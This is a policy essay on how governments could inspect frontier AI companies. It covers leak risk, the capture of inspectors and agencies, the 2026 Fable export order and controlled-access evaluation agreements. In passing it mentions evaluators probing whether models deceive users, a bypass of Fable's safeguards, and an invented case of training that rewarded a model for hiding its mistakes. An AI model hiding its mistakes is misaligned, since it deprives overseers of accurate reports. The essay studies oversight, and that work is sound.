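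Inspectors add risk even if a capable state can already break in, because they offer a route for intelligence services and competitors that could not manage a sophisticated hack. They may also learn things that a hacker could not find because nobody has written them down. Companies are also improving their defences. According to ynet, an Anthropic spokesman said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of staff to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that, by its estimate, companies can introduce within six to 12 months. Lawmakers should design inspection for companies that have introduced such controls, since a law will probably still be in force after today's security gaps have closed.

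The stronger part of the reply is that inspectors can find weak security. METR's tester found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could later examine the measures that protect weights. In another RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They expected mandatory standards, backed by in-person inspections and break-in tests by government experts, to provide the most security of the options they considered for AI, but also to burden companies the most. The government also knows things about foreign spies that companies do not. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the *Financial Times* that the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments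 and specialised expertise.

Inspectors might not need to find much to offset the risk they bring. Suppose hackers have a 10 per cent chance each year of stealing a secret that 30 insiders know, and the total risk, including the insiders, is 11.3 per cent. Adding 20 inspectors leaves the company no worse off if their advice cuts the risk from hackers by about a tenth, to 9.1 per cent. If their agency also keeps copies, with the 3 per cent risk used earlier, their advice has to cut the risk from hackers by more than a third. The first target seems realistic for a competent team, but the second looks much harder.

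The team has to be competent in the right subject, though. People who study whether models deceive their users may not be good at catching spies, and Anthropic's METR team was not chosen to do that. A list of security faults is also dangerous. The consultants in *TIME*'s story, who had visited a data centre with former special forces soldiers, circulated their full report in the White House but published only a redacted version.

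Strong security would also restrict the inspectors. RAND's main recommendation for protecting ideas is to divide them into compartments, so that no one person knows everything. At security level four, no insider should be able to assemble a complete set. At level five, nobody works across the most sensitive compartments, researchers face travel restrictions, and some may have to live on site. Such a system is meant to exclude anyone who can go anywhere and read anything, including an inspector. A regulator could assign different inspectors to different compartments and show their chief only their conclusions, but this would make them more likely to miss a danger that shows up only when someone puts the pieces together.

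RAND's measures for level four also include planting false information to trace leaks. A company might give each reader a slightly different version of a document and see which version turns up at a rival. Doing this to an inspector would mislead the regulator. The law could require the company to tell the head of the inspectorate in advance which details were false, so that nobody relied on them.

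### Inspectors who answer to another state

The calculation of insider risk does not apply when the inspector works openly for a rival government. Nobody has to recruit him, because reporting what he sees is already his job. The "whole-lab inspection" that AI Frontiers proposes for American and Chinese companies would set equal terms for both sides, but the side with the better methods would give away more than it learned.

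International inspections can also be used for spying, as the United Nations found in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. Iraq hid much of what it had, and UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed inspectors, surveillance flights and listening equipment from governments, above all the United States. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. In March *The Washington Post* reported that the equipment relaying pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras had also concealed devices for intercepting Iraqi military communications, without UNSCOM's knowledge.

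By then the inspections had already collapsed. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq did not let inspectors back in until November 2002. Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM from the beginning, so the spying alone does not explain the collapse. But it confirmed Iraq's allegations and made it harder for other governments to defend the inspectors. The UN replaced UNSCOM with a body that paid its inspectors itself. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give the inspectors intelligence but would get none in return. These reforms were sensible, but paying inspectors directly does not stop an intelligence service from using one it has already recruited.

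An international AI inspectorate would probably face the same dependence. Most people who understand frontier models have worked for a few companies, mainly in the United States and China. Each government would suspect the other's experts.

Inspection by friendly governments carries less risk. An American company would have more reason to fear that someone would hack British or European officials' files than that the officials themselves were spying on it. The European Commission could limit the danger of hacking by examining a model on the company's own computers instead of taking a copy.

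Rival states can reduce the risk by checking less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear material. The agency would start with evaluations and monitoring and later try out inspections of data centres. One technique the paper describes sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is calculating.

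This would protect secrets far better than letting a rival's officials read the logs. It could help enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but it couldn't show whether a model deceives its users or how well a company monitors its agents. The limit would also need regular revision. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or other changes made large concentrations of chips less important. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 80,000 chips today would need only 10,000 two years from now, and inspectors looking for 80,000 would miss it.

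## How inspectors and agencies can be captured, by firms or by politicians

An overseer is captured when his judgement favours an interest other than the public's. An inspector may keep every secret he learns, but he is useless if he stops looking for problems or looks only for those his superiors want to find. Most research on capture concerns firms that win over their regulators. It suggests that money easily corrupts private auditors whom the firm chooses, while government examiners tend to become lenient for other reasons. In American AI policy during 2026, however, the best-documented pressure on government evaluators came from politicians.

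### How a firm wins over an inspector

A firm rarely needs to bribe anyone, because it can hire an official later at several times his salary or give a private evaluator another contract. The raise would be large in AI, since the ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year and frontier developers pay experienced researchers far more. People already move easily between government and AI firms. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, joined OpenAI in June 2026 (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). Ball was never an inspector, and his change of job doesn't suggest that he did OpenAI any favours.

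An inspector also depends on the firm to explain what he is looking at. If an engineer tells him that an alarm comes from a known software fault, he usually has nobody else to ask. The firm can also influence what he examines without lying, by answering easy questions the same day and hard ones after three weeks. An inspector with a report to finish will gradually ask more of the easy ones.

Inspectors can also be captured through daily contact with the people they inspect. In a 2013 study of the financial crisis, the law professor James Kwak argued that regulators pick up the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially, which he called "cultural capture". This could easily happen at an AI laboratory, since many of its staff share an inspector's worries about AI and believe that their company is the careful one. An inspector who comes to agree may overlook a fault because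 he doesn't want a less careful rival to get ahead, without gaining anything himself or thinking of himself as captured.

### The price of silence

Jean Tirole, in a 1986 paper on collusion in organisations, and later Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole together, worked out what it takes to keep an inspector honest when a firm can pay him to keep quiet. In a simple version of their model, the inspector sometimes finds evidence that would cost the firm an amount D if he reported it. He can hide the evidence but cannot invent any. The firm would pay up to D for his silence. Only a fraction k of that reaches him, because the two of them have to disguise the payment, for example as salary in a later job. He reports the evidence only if his reward for doing so, s, is at least as large as what the firm can offer:

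s ≥ k × D

If an inspector's silence is worth $50 million to the firm and 2 per cent of that can reach the inspector as later salary, the reward for reporting a problem must be worth at least $1 million to the inspector. That reward can include cash, a promotion, a good reputation and the satisfaction of doing the job properly, which presumably keeps many inspectors honest even when the other rewards are much smaller.

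A heavier fine deters the firm from breaking the rules, but it also raises the amount the firm would pay for an inspector's silence. If the fine is $400 million, the firm could spend up to that much to avoid it, and under the formula the inspector's reward has to rise to $8 million.

The assumption that inspectors cannot invent evidence is doubtful for AI, because whether a model is dangerous is partly a matter of opinion. An inspector paid $1 million for every serious finding would soon report many, whether or not they were justified. A regulator should instead reward accuracy, which requires some way to check the inspector's work.

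### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on the capture of inspectors by firms took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit, and they chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the results were unreliable. Plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the measurements.

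The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions and put a random half under new rules. Each plant in that half had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit. Each reading had a 20 per cent chance of an unannounced repeat by an independent agency, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

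Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely in this way. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules and not from better auditors.

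This is strong evidence that a firm which picks and pays its auditor can get the answer it wants. It doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. AI would also be harder to check than a chimney, which an independent agency can go back and measure again two weeks later. A second AI evaluator can rerun a test on the same checkpoint, but has no instrument for checking a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is "very low".

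### Bank examiners who went easy, and what became of them

Banks do not pay the government examiners who inspect them, so any leniency must have another cause. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studies American banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting. A timetable sets the order, so a bank cannot choose the easier examiner, and the same bank gets ratings from both within a few years.

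Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Under federal examiners, banks also reported worse loans, lower profits and larger capital reserves. States with relatively lenient examiners had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that state examiners were seeking jobs in banking and found none. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources.

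Local loyalty would strongly influence officials who oversee AI companies. A California official knows how much tax the companies and their staff pay the state, and a federal official constantly hears that regulation will hand the lead to China. Either might go easy on a company without seeking personal gain, so limiting the jobs officials can take later would not help.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of bank regulators through published CVs and found that more examiners left for banks when enforcement was intense. If banks hired examiners as a reward for leniency, more would be expected to leave when enforcement was slack. Lucca and colleagues suggest that banks hire examiners for their knowledge of the rules. An ambitious examiner then gains by being expert and demanding, and perhaps by keeping the rules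 complicated.

These data show flows of people across states and years, so a particular examiner may still have gone easy on a particular bank. AI may not follow the same pattern, because an examiner who offends one bank can apply to thousands of others, while an AI evaluator has perhaps six large employers and would have few left to apply to after offending several of them.

### The New York Fed at Goldman Sachs

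In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the bank's examiners had missed the build-up to the financial crisis. Beim reported that the staff deferred too much to the banks they examined and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. They discussed criticisms until everyone could agree, which left little criticism in the end. One employee told him of seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

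The New York Fed hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in October 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* used the recordings in their reporting in 2014. In one recording, a senior supervisor called a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady" and planned to press Goldman about it, but at the meeting he raised the point politely near the end.

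The New York Fed rejected her account and said she lost her job because of her performance. She sued, and the courts dismissed the case because the whistleblower law did not cover her complaint. They did not decide whether she was right about Goldman. Beim had described much the same habits two years before she arrived, which supports her account, since one dissatisfied employee's recordings would be weak evidence by themselves.

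Segarra, the expert the New York Fed brought in, found a problem, and her managers overruled her. Neither she nor Beim described a bribe or a job offer. An AI inspectorate could likewise waste excellent technical staff by overruling them. The NRC partly addresses this with a formal dissent procedure, under which an employee who disagrees with a decision can file an objection that the agency must answer in writing.

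### Who pays AI evaluators, and who they know

AI evaluators in 2026 resemble the auditors in Gujarat more than bank examiners, because they depend on the company for their next invitation. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that the arrangement risks repeating the mistakes of bond ratings. Before the 2008 crisis, bond sellers could shop among agencies for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

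Paying evaluators from a pool would help most with those who sell their services, such as Apollo Research. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), although it accepted free computing from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. METR needs access more than fees, and a company that disliked its conclusions could still stop inviting it if a pool paid for its work. In Gujarat the plants could not dismiss their auditors, and a pool for AI evaluators without that rule would omit the more important half of the reform. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have asked companies to give several groups equal access, which would at least stop a company from relying on whichever group was friendliest.

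Few people are qualified to do the work, and many of them know one another. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. People in the field reply that the field has always been small, and that former laboratory staff are well suited to evaluating models.

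Critics also charge that some evaluators belong to a single ideological circle, effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard an AI catastrophe as one of the gravest risks to humanity. The charge has some basis, but it isn't clear how this would bias their judgments. Shared beliefs might lead evaluators to exaggerate danger, while friendships might lead them to excuse a company. METR's review of Anthropic's automated research is some evidence against both biases, because it found the company's argument inadequate but agreed that the risk had been low.

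A few reviews can't settle the matter, and a company could reasonably ask for at least one evaluator from outside the group. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients, but it depends on government contracts and so has reasons to please the government.

### The federal evaluators and the White House

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has lost some of its freedom. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April 2026 the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his arrival. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop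 publishing its assessments of models. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

In November two former officials said that staff at the US centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* adds that the centre has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At $250,000 per person, including overheads, 40 staff would use up the whole budget, leaving nothing for computers.

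A White House official gave an innocent explanation for the move, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made it necessary. Some people also think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. No report shows that anyone has altered a finding, but the centre no longer publishes its findings, so outsiders couldn't tell if someone had.

Lack of money also leaves the centre open to influence from the companies. After its dispute with the government in June, Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to assign technical staff to work alongside government testers and to supply "a significant compute allocation" for their research. The offer is useful and probably sincere, but it would leave the testers relying on Anthropic, the company they are testing, for both computers and expertise.

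Politicians need only a few people to control a technical agency. In June 2020 the first Trump administration placed two appointees with no public health background at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Officials told the Associated Press that their task was to keep an eye on the director and the scientists (*White House puts political operatives at CDC to try to control info*). Within weeks one of the appointees was acting chief of staff. It was unclear how much they changed the agency's work. Similar appointees at an AI inspectorate could also get access to companies' secrets.

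### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable returned on 1 July, after the department lifted the order.

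The government and Anthropic describe the cause differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says that Anthropic refused to pull back a model whose safeguards had failed, and that it was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic later ran its own tests of the one attack that Fable had demonstrated and found that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could also produce it. The company adds that researchers at the federal testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but the centre was no longer publishing anything that might confirm or deny this.

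Some people consider the order retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Michael had called its chief executive "a liar". Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks a fair observer could see personal animosity as a factor. The evidence against retaliation is that the warning came from a large technology company and concerned a real technique, and that OpenAI also limited a release that month at the government's request. The government has not published its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ordered Anthropic but only asked OpenAI on technical or personal grounds.

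Officials did all of this without an inspector inside Anthropic. That weakens the argument that inspection would give the government a new way to pressure companies, since it already has a powerful one. If the government had had some independent staff who knew the safeguards well, it might have settled the technical question in an afternoon. But inspectors would also give a hostile official more material to use against a company. Every laboratory has faults in its logs, and an official who wanted to punish one company could have all of its faults written up while ignoring the same faults at another.

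### Other uses that politicians might make of access

Officials can use their powers to favour firms as well as punish them. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Choosing organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure was sensible, but officials who can decide which firms get the strongest model, without published criteria, can also help their friends. Rasser sees a different kind of favour, because the government acted on one technology company's unvalidated claims about another. Amazon, which made the claims, competes with Anthropic in some respects, but it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and had little obvious reason to harm it.

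The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, mainly fears censorship. It argues that no statute, threshold or duty to publish reasons limits what the executive may do to an AI company, so a president could withdraw a model because he found it "too woke". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not ease this worry when he wrote that the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (reported in Bove 2026). He may have meant only that Anthropic had repaired a safeguard. So far there is no public evidence that officials have ordered a model withdrawn over its opinions.

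New York is putting its AI oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, whose head was once accused of coercing insurers. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun group claimed that the official had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated breaches if they stopped doing business with the group. The Supreme Court held unanimously that such coercion, if proved, would violate the First Amendment. An appeals court later found the official immune from damages.

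A government may also want the technology for itself. Mondaq's *License To Model* argues that the United States is seeking unfettered access to AI for its own use, including warfare, while restricting access abroad. Inspection could help it get that access. An official who sees an unreleased model break into test systems learns that the model is dangerous, but also that it could be used as a weapon, and intelligence agencies may then want to use it. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the licence requirement for Fable ended after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Those commitments mostly concern testing, and Anthropic says that they build on nearly two years of cooperation. Even so, a company that has just lost its best product for 18 days is in a poor position to refuse further government requests.

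### Making silence expensive

Remedies against capture by firms reduce what the firm can offer or raise the risk of accepting it. Some of them would affect the $1 million reward in the earlier example as follows, again using invented figures.

| Arrangement | Reward needed for an honest report |
|---|---|
| One inspector, with no safeguards | $1 million |
| A cooling-off period halves the share of the firm's money that can reach him | $500,000 |
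| A repeat inspection has a 20% chance of exposing his silence, which would cost him $2 million in lost earnings | $600,000 |
| Two inspectors see the same evidence, so the firm must split its money between them | $500,000 |
| All three safeguards together | None |

With all three in place, the firm can get at most $250,000 to each inspector, while an inspector who stays silent loses an average of $400,000 because of the repeat inspection.

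Cooling-off periods are the most popular remedy but probably not the most valuable. Research on bank examiners offers little evidence that the prospect of a later industry job makes them lenient. A year away from AI work is also a long time in a field that changes every few months, so good candidates may refuse the post. A government could pay inspectors during the wait, and $300,000 per person would still be much less than a $1 million reward. It could also limit the ban to companies the inspector had examined.

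Rotating inspectors helps prevent capture through friendship and habit, and Wills recommends it for supervisors at least every five years. But rotation also loses expertise. If an inspector needs six months to understand a company's systems, moving him every two years wastes a quarter of his time, and moving him every five years wastes a tenth. The company will know that he detects the least when he is new, so a team should replace one member at a time. Rotation does little if the firm picks the replacement. Gujarat barred auditors from staying with a plant for more than three years in a row, but nearly a third of audits were still false.

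Paying evaluators centrally has the best evidence behind it, provided that someone other than the company assigns them and someone else repeats part of their work. If California assigns evaluators, as its experts suggested it might, it should also pay for repeat checks.

Overlapping agencies help against both kinds of capture. Agarwal and colleagues measured leniency by comparing state and federal examiners, neither of whom was likely to report it about themselves. A president who can silence a federal testing centre has no authority over British or Californian evaluators, although he can put pressure on their governments. But companies would have to answer similar questions several times and trust more agencies with their secrets.

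### Limiting what politicians can order

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency for AI security reviews, with specific emergency powers and protection against capture. He answers the objection that such an agency would be captured by arguing that the present system is worse because it relies on private claims and closed-door pressure. This argument is persuasive up to a point, but legal independence now gives an agency only weak protection. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed a member of the NRC before the member's term ended, although Congress had designed the agency to be independent.

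A duty to publish reasons depends less on who runs the agency. Officials couldn't publish instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, but they could have said in June what kind of attack they feared, how Fable differed from models that stayed on sale, and what Anthropic had to do to get it back on sale. Written reasons would have made it harder to hide retaliation and easier to defend a sound decision. The same applies to routine inspections, where evaluators' rights to publish provide some of this protection.

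Courts can then test the reasons. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the Fable order on 23 June, although the Cato Institute had suggested that nobody could. Cato is right, however, that review is weak. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency, so the customer had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers. That argument is serious. According to Mondaq, the department had advised companies three times since 2009 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress is still considering a bill to bring such access under export controls. But most models would be obsolete before such a case reached a final judgment. An emergency order that lapsed after ten days unless a judge extended it would suit AI better. The government could still act immediately, but would have to show a judge its evidence to keep the order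 in force.

Since 1998, federal law has made it a crime for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask the Internal Revenue Service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer, and tax officials who receive such a request must report it. Congress could apply the same rule to inspections of AI companies, and could forbid inspectors to pass what they learn to officials who buy or build weapons. The Justice Department would have to prosecute any breach, but it also answers to the president. The duty to report may therefore be more useful than the threat of prison, because it gives a junior official who gets an improper call a legal reason to write it down.

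## The terms on which outsiders are let in: controlled access and the 2026 agreements

In court cases and arms inspections, outsiders have for decades examined industrial secrets under rules that limit what they can copy or take away. This is called controlled access. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with outside evaluators in autumn 2026 use some of the same rules. Their main weakness is that if the two sides disagree about what an evaluator may see or publish, the company usually decides.

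### One day under controlled access

Suppose a government inspector wants to know whether a company's training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. This example is invented, but most of the rules in it come from patent lawsuits and arms control.

The company learns the outsider's name in advance and can object. In American patent cases, one side often has to show its source code to the other side's expert. A model order from the federal court for northern California requires each side to disclose its expert's employers and recent clients, and excludes people who work for a competitor. If the owner of the code objects to an expert, a judge can decide. In nuclear inspection, a government can refuse inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) proposes, and no judge reviews the refusal. Iran barred several in September 2023. By the agency's count, Iran had then removed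 about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for that country. An AI company with the same right could keep out anyone who had embarrassed it. A statute could instead let the company refuse a few people a year without giving reasons, as lawyers can when they choose a jury, and require it to justify any other refusals.

The inspector leaves his phone in a locker at the door and works on a company laptop in a locked room. Under the California order, the code sits on a secured computer with no network connection, and the expert may not copy any of it onto another device. The owner may watch the expert, but only to check for copying. Using a company laptop also leaves less for hackers to find if they get into the inspector's own office. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they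 reached nothing sensitive.

An inspector can search the training code and records but cannot change them, and the company's software logs every search. If a secret later turns up at a rival, the log will show whether the inspector had read it. But the company can also see from the log what the inspector suspects, and an engineer could prepare an explanation overnight. A third party could keep the log instead and open it only after a suspected leak.

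An inspector of an AI laboratory, like METR's team at OpenAI, would probably have to leave most of the reading to AI agents, so he would need a capable model and plenty of computing power inside the room. A room designed for lawyers, whose experts mostly read code, would suit him badly in this respect.

Suppose an inspector asks for a file on a model's architecture and the company refuses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a useful rule for this. If one government accuses another of breaking the treaty, inspectors can go to the suspected site, but the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, which the treaty calls managed access. The host must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in some other way. Similarly, the AI company might withhold its architecture file but test, in front of the inspector, how much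 of the model's reasoning people can still read.

No government used this procedure in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well it works against a determined cheat. It also lets the host keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Traces of a nerve agent may outlast that delay, but an engineer can delete a log in seconds. AI inspectors would need the power, before arriving, to order a company to preserve its records.

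Managed access also allows inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random when the host won't open all of them. The same idea would work for training records. Suppose the company trained its model in 200 separate runs and is willing to show only 20. If the company chooses the 20, it can leave out every bad one. If the inspector draws them at random, and 10 of the 200 runs rewarded hiding mistakes, the chance that he misses all 10 is

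(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 34 per cent.

He therefore has a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one bad run after seeing a tenth of the material. If he draws 40 runs, the chance is 90 per cent. Random selection helps much less with a rare fault, since he would miss a single bad run in nine out of ten draws of 20.

When the inspector leaves, a company reviewer reads his notes. The reviewer may strike out material in categories both sides agreed on beforehand, but may not remove a figure just because it is awkward. The company keeps a full copy in a sealed safe so that a judge can later compare the two versions. The IAEA's standard agreement similarly lets especially sensitive design information stay in the host country, as long as inspectors can return to examine it.

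Even a strict routine like this can fail when someone writes up the results, because a locked room doesn't control what goes into the report. In 2012 Samsung's lawyers shared an expert report with their client without blacking out all the confidential terms of Apple's patent licences, including one with Nokia. More than 50 Samsung employees received it. A judge attributed the disclosure to carelessness, and in 2014 ordered the law firm to pay about $2 million of Apple's and Nokia's costs.

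No rule can make an inspector forget what they have seen. The California order therefore bars people who have seen the other side's technical secrets from working on patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends. A federal appeals court has explained that people find it very hard to set aside what they have learned. A cooling-off period for AI evaluators would work the same way, by giving secrets time to become outdated, which in AI may take only a year or two.

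Enrichment plants are a fairly encouraging precedent. In the early 1980s six countries with centrifuge programmes agreed with inspectors on access to the halls where centrifuges enrich uranium. Inspectors could enter at short notice, but only a limited number of times a year. They look for signs that the operator has rearranged the pipes to make bomb-grade material, which they can do without studying how the machines work. The most damaging known leak of centrifuge designs came from a subcontractor's employee, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the early 1970s and took the designs to Pakistan.

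### The inspection treaty that failed in 2001

Concern about companies' secrets contributed to the failure of one proposed inspection system. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while running an enormous secret programme. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, opened some of them to visits, and allowed investigations of suspected breaches. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. One of his reasons was that it would put confidential business information at risk.

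The American drug industry had lobbied against routine visits, with some justification, since a company may spend years improving a strain of microbe that a visitor could in principle carry off on a swab.

But Mahley also argued that the inspections would endanger national security and would not catch cheats, since much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. The US government had secrets of its own to protect. That September *The New York Times* revealed that it had been secretly researching defences against germ weapons, with some of the work close to the limits of the treaty.

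Industry secrecy probably did more to weaken the draft than to defeat it. To reassure companies and governments, negotiators had given the host country a great deal of control over what visitors would see, so opponents could argue, with reason, that visits would find nothing. If commercial secrets had been the only obstacle, the United States could have asked for more protection, but it rejected the whole approach. Dozens of other governments, some with large drug industries, had been ready to finish the text.

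A decade earlier, American chemical manufacturers had instead helped work out the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, hosted trial inspections, and urged the Senate to ratify the treaty. Before the pandemic, inspectors visited around 240 commercial chemical sites a year. By bargaining early, the manufacturers got rules they could accept. Anthropic and OpenAI are in a similar position now, because the terms they accept voluntarily will probably influence any that Congress or California later imposes.

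### How Anthropic came to give up its veto

In September, the companies made promises they had not yet worked out how to keep. Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Accenture as the first partner for embedded evaluation. It acknowledged that many details were unsettled and no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

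On the same day, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Their minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that evaluators should not belong to frontier developers, accept rewards that depend on their findings, or have other significant commercial business with the companies. Accenture seems to fail the last condition, because in December 2025 it had announced a partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 of its staff would learn to use Claude.

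The harder argument was over publication. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It wanted developers to allow timely publication and let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access.

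Anthropic announced its terms for METR the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was redacted. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes both rules. Under them, outside pressure does part of what a judge does in a patent case. If METR announced that Anthropic had removed something without good reason, journalists and legislators would ask what it was, although nobody could make Anthropic produce it.

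The six METR employees have company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, though Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture, after an internal review, when the question depends on it. The six also keep their work from METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. That reduces the number of people who could leak, but the six cannot ask those colleagues whether a finding looks odd.

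Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need its permission to publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. According to Reuters, Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. These include its partnership with Accenture, which it had promised employee-like access a month earlier.

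### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's four agreements of 16 November are narrower and differ a good deal from one another. The table compares them with Anthropic's. A dash marks a term missing from the published accounts.

| Agreement | People and time | What they may see | Which employees they may talk to | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, with no announced end date | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Employees generally, within the same exceptions | Findings without approval; Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance |
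| Anthropic and Accenture | A five-year investment | Access like an employee's, as promised in September; less than METR in October | Employees generally, as promised in September | Less freedom than METR |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data, rewards and monitoring records | Those OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, including of evidence |
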